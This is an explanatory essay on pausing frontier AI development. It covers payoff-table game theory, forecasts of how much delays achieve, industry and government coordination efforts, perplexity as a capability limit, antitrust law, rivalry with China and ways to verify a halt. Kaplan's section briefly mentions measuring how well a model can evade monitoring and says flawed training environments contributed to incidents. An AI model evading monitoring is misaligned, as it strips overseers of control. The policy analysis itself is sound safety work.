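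Some disagreements about halting are about values, and better evidence would not settle them. Two people who accept the calculation about delayed cures can still disagree about whether to count future generations. Someone who does will favour a halt even if it reduces the risk of extinction by a tiny amount. They may also disagree about consent, since an AI developer takes risks on behalf of people who were never asked, unlike a patient who accepts a risky treatment. They may also disagree about how much monitoring to accept in exchange for safety.

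People also differ on whether breaking a promise is bad in itself. Karnofsky wants outsiders to judge a revised policy on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is wrong. His critics reply that people relied on the old commitment. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalls Anthropic employees presenting the policy as an explicit commitment and inviting outsiders to hold the company to it.

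Another commenter doubts that Karnofsky has been consistent. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he thought it plausible that the right course was decades of pauses, broken only by small steps forward. In 2024, he wrote that a developer without the necessary safeguards should not deploy or even store a dangerous model, though he allowed for an escape clause if less careful rivals were close behind. By 2026, he believed that promising to pause unilaterally had never been a good idea. He still thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances, which he describes in a private document. But he has "very low confidence" that anyone could turn them into the kind of reliable rule an if-then commitment requires.

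Amodei has moved in the other direction, though not as far. In October 2023, he said in an interview that stopping, whether indefinitely or for a set time, did not make much sense to him. In September 2026, he wrote that recent progress had convinced him that companies must slow down. Two months later, he still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. This is also a conditional commitment to halt, with no stated test for when the condition is met.

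Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, questions whether conditions make a promise easier to obtain. He points out that a company that would pause only if its rivals did would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their behaviour, which companies seldom do. He therefore thinks it may be no harder to persuade a company to stop for a limited time and see whether the others follow.

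## Can one developer stop while its rivals continue?

A developer can stop alone, and OpenAI and Anthropic both did so for short periods in 2026. But a company that stops falls behind its rivals and removes only part of the danger. For that reason, the heads of both companies now want the whole industry to slow down together. By early December, the leading companies had not agreed on a limit, a way to check compliance or a penalty for exceeding the limit.

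### The competition argument

If one company halts and its rivals continue, they may build the dangerous system anyway. The company that halted would lose customers, staff and influence, and the public would be hardly any safer. So even a company that would gladly halt if everyone else did has a reason to continue, and so does each of its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each do better by betraying the other, though both would be better off if neither did.

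In this illustrative example, developers A and B must each decide whether to halt, and each would lose 100 in a catastrophe. If only one continues, it gains 4 in profit and influence, and the other loses 4 in business. The chance of a catastrophe is 1% if both halt, 4% if one continues and 5% if both continue. A developer that continues alone therefore gains 4 and has an expected loss of 4 from catastrophe, for a net of 0. The one that halts loses 4 in business and has the same expected loss from catastrophe, for a net of −8.

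| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | A −1, B −1 | A −8, B 0 |
| A continues | A 0, B −8 | A −5, B −5 |

Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to halt or continue. If B halts, A gets a payoff of −1 by halting and 0 by continuing. If B continues, A gets −8 by halting and −5 by continuing. A does better by continuing in both cases, and so does B. Both therefore continue and get −5 each, when they could have had −1 each if both had halted, even though neither has misjudged the danger.

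Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if one developer continues and 11% if both do. Some people at the companies would put the danger higher. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, considers a genuine loss of control "entirely possible" if nobody acts.

| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | A −1, B −1 | A −14, B −6 |
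| A continues | A −6, B −14 | A −11, B −11 |

If B halts, A now prefers to halt too, because continuing alone would gain it 4 but add nine percentage points of risk. If B continues, A still does better by continuing. Each developer wants to do whatever the other does, so its choice depends on whether it trusts the other to halt. If A thinks B will halt with probability p, halting is worth −14 + 13p to A and continuing is worth −11 + 5p. A should halt if p is above 37.5%.

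Trust would not help under the original payoffs, because A would continue even if it were certain that B had halted. The payoffs have to change. A penalty of more than 1 for continuing would make halting the best reply to a rival that halts, and a penalty of more than 3 would make halting best whatever the rival did. An equal reward for halting would have the same effect.

Amodei thinks companies do get rewards for being careful. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He admits that although leading the field makes a company's example more powerful, it also speeds the field up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race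 to be safe. The rewards may also be too small to make up for the losses from a halt. OpenAI said its September pause had "a real competitive cost".

Companies may also disagree about the danger. If A believes the higher probabilities and B the lower ones, B will continue whatever A does, and A will continue because it knows this. Anthropic follows similar reasoning in its policy, which does not require a delay when a careless competitor is close behind.

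The example leaves out two things that favour halting. Companies can watch each other and change course, so one could stop for a few weeks to see whether the others followed. And the payoffs cover only the two developers, while a catastrophe would also harm everyone else. A government that counted those losses would want a halt at a much lower risk than either company would.

### What does one company's delay achieve?

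Anthropic delayed pretraining by six weeks, a real case of one company slowing down. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group made the estimate with its own model of AI progress, which it uses to project how much later AI would reach certain milestones under a given policy. Lifland, a member of the group, adds that the model probably underestimates the effect slightly.

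Using the same model, the group found a larger effect from a rule about how companies use new AI models. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. If developers followed such a rule for as long as AI was speeding up its own development, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The effect is probably larger because the wait applies to every new model, whereas Anthropic has delayed only one training run.

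Nobody can test these forecasts yet, and they depend on how much AI will speed up AI research. The comparison between the two measures may be more reliable than either number, since both come from the same model. The estimates also leave open whether rivals would copy Anthropic, and a delay worth three days could matter much more if it persuaded other companies to stop.

### Attempts to slow down together

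On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. At the same time, it disclosed that its AI, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the company's code.

Employees of several companies followed on 28 July with a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signatories. Perez reports 1,293 signatories, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind.

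Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints a statement in which lab employees wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. The signatures are good evidence that many insiders want the option of a joint slowdown, but not that they would agree on when to use it.

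In a letter the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the legislators who led the writing of three state laws on frontier AI urged AI companies to work together until alignment and safety had caught up. They thought coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Amodei published an essay on 12 September proposing a three-step plan. First, companies would give outside evaluators access similar to what employees have. Democratic governments and the industry would then govern the pace of AI together. Finally, the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day. A company can take only the first step by itself, and Anthropic has taken it.

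At the end of September, six companies signed a White House accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord might improve safety inside each company, but it does not assure any of them that the others will stop.

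In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei proposed a law under which companies would assess risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Officials could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Such a law would address the payoffs as well as the lack of trust, because every American developer would face the same penalty. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed.

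OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

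Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Their proposal therefore only outlines a trigger and a restart condition, and it includes no outside decision-maker or penalty.

### Can perplexity measure the limit?

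Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as a shared measure. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, or small piece of text. Testers measure perplexity by showing the model text it has not seen before and recording the probability it gave to each actual next token. The pretraining loss is the average of −ln(probability), and perplexity is e raised to that loss.

Suppose a model gave the right token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another. Its perplexity over the two would be 4, which means it was as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing among four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1.

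Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most methods for building AI systems draw on the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict text, so better prediction is a good guide to progress. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, also shows progress that a limit on computing power would not capture. If a developer finds a way to train a better model on the same chips, the perplexity score will improve while the computing power stays the same.

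Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, looked at 13 of the scores Pachocki published for OpenAI's models, going back to GPT-3.5. Each score measures a model's loss on unseen material from OpenAI's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and about seven times faster after that. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small.

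Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but warned of three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

Loss does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

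Companies could also cheat easily, by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while it stays just as capable. A limit on pretraining might push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which models practise tasks, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic also warns that companies could use the time to look for better training methods.

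Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to estimate how much progress a perplexity limit would allow. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as the best models improved overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same were true of frontier models, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure the same would be true, especially since companies would put more effort into other methods once they could no longer improve pretraining.

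OpenAI's history also suggests that a perplexity limit would still allow much AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company's pretraining scores barely improved in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, so almost all of its progress came from later stages of training. He adds that scores from different companies are hard to compare because they depend on the test data and on how each model divides text into tokens. A shared limit would need a common test that no company had trained on.

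Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are more directly related to the danger but harder to measure. A workable limit might use perplexity as an early warning and the other measures to decide whether to stop.

### Antitrust law

American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to delay products could look like a cartel, even if its purpose is safety.

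On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Anthropic's Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks between companies, while OpenAI's Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. If a court accepted the subscribers' argument, executives might hesitate even to endorse each other's proposals.

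A company can still decide to halt by itself. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as each company individually adopting the common limits. This approach is probably safer legally than a contract, but it gives rivals less assurance, because a company can drop its own limit at any time.

The problem is harder when one company's discovery obliges others to stop. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes such a scheme, in which several developers pause after a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that a company should pause if it found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That agreement does not settle whether a company should also pause because of a rival's model.

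Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, November 2026). A broad exemption might let companies use safety agreements to fix prices or keep out newcomers. A law that required every developer to stop would avoid the antitrust problem, since companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other.

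### Rivals abroad and open models

A US law would not bind developers in China. Axios quotes the Treasury as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In a passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a six-week halt by every American company would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

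This allows short halts but not long ones. Amodei thinks the United States has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions, and he supports further chip controls to preserve that advantage. Lifland thinks a slowdown must last many years and would probably require an international agreement. The lead might also shrink more slowly than the calculation suggests. Some developers train their models on the outputs of stronger American ones, a practice called distillation, and they would have less to copy if American companies released nothing new.

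Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are harder to include in a halt. If their developers stopped work, other people could keep training downloaded copies. Ivanov's result suggests that such models could become considerably more capable without new pretraining. Companies that sell access to their models also have a reason not to stop, because a free open model that catches up can take their customers.

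A halt could still apply to models not yet published. Before putting a model's weights online, a developer might have to show that the model would remain safe after strangers had retrained it. This would restrict the most dangerous open models without banning the rest. Anthropic has written that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", according to the software developer Simon Willison.

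### How could anyone check that a halt is real?

In the example with the higher probabilities, A would halt if it were more than 37.5% confident that B would too. Inspectors could raise that confidence. They could also reduce the harm to A of being wrong, because A could resume work soon after they caught B cheating. Suppose inspectors watched both developers, and early detection halved, from 4 to 2, both what a developer could gain by continuing alone and what its rival would lose. A would then halt if it were more than 12.5% confident that B would.

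One approach is to monitor computing power. A large pretraining run uses so many chips for so long that it is difficult to hide. Inspectors would need a register of the chips and their locations, which they could compare with data centres' electricity use. The pattern of network traffic might then be enough to show what the chips were doing, because pretraining connects thousands of chips on one job, while serving customers mostly involves many smaller jobs. This would be less intrusive than inspecting a weapon's code, which the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence expected few states to allow.

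Reinforcement learning is harder to detect than pretraining because the model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does when it serves customers. Research experiments can also be small enough to go unnoticed among a company's ordinary work. Chip monitoring would therefore work best for a halt on pretraining alone, but such a halt achieves little if other research continues.

Embedded evaluators could fill some of the gaps by reading the schedule of training jobs, comparing it with the company's spending and asking staff about anything unexplained. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Altman has committed OpenAI to doing the same, according to Perez. But an evaluator at Anthropic cannot tell Anthropic what OpenAI is doing. To support a joint halt, evaluators would need similar access at every leading company and permission to report violations to the other companies.

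Companies have commercial reasons to resist this. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's perplexity scores gave competitors a clearer picture of its position, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence about how fast its research was moving. Evaluators could reveal less to competitors by reporting only whether a company had exceeded the agreed limit. This would disclose little about the company's methods and would probably carry less antitrust risk than letting rivals exchange their plans directly.

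### Talks between governments

The United States and China have taken a first step towards sharing information. In September 2026, when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House announced a move to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomes the move. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't commit either country to halt or to let the other check its data centres.

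The same month, Altman told the United Nations Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, OpenAI says it wants a mechanism for making national and international standards compatible, with common measurements and common rules for reporting incidents. It thinks the United States should lead this work. Common measurements would be useful for a halt, since two countries cannot verify a limit that they measure differently.

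Lifland wants the United States to pause before there is any agreement, partly to show China that it is serious about negotiating one. If the talks failed and China's leaders were determined to race, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Amodei rejects a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Whether Lifland's plan would work depends on how China's leaders see the danger. If they think the danger is high, as in the second version of the example, an American pause could persuade them that halting is safe. If they think it is low, they would use the time to catch up. The American lead is long enough to test which is true with a pause of a month or two, provided inspectors or intelligence agencies could tell whether Chinese developers had slowed.
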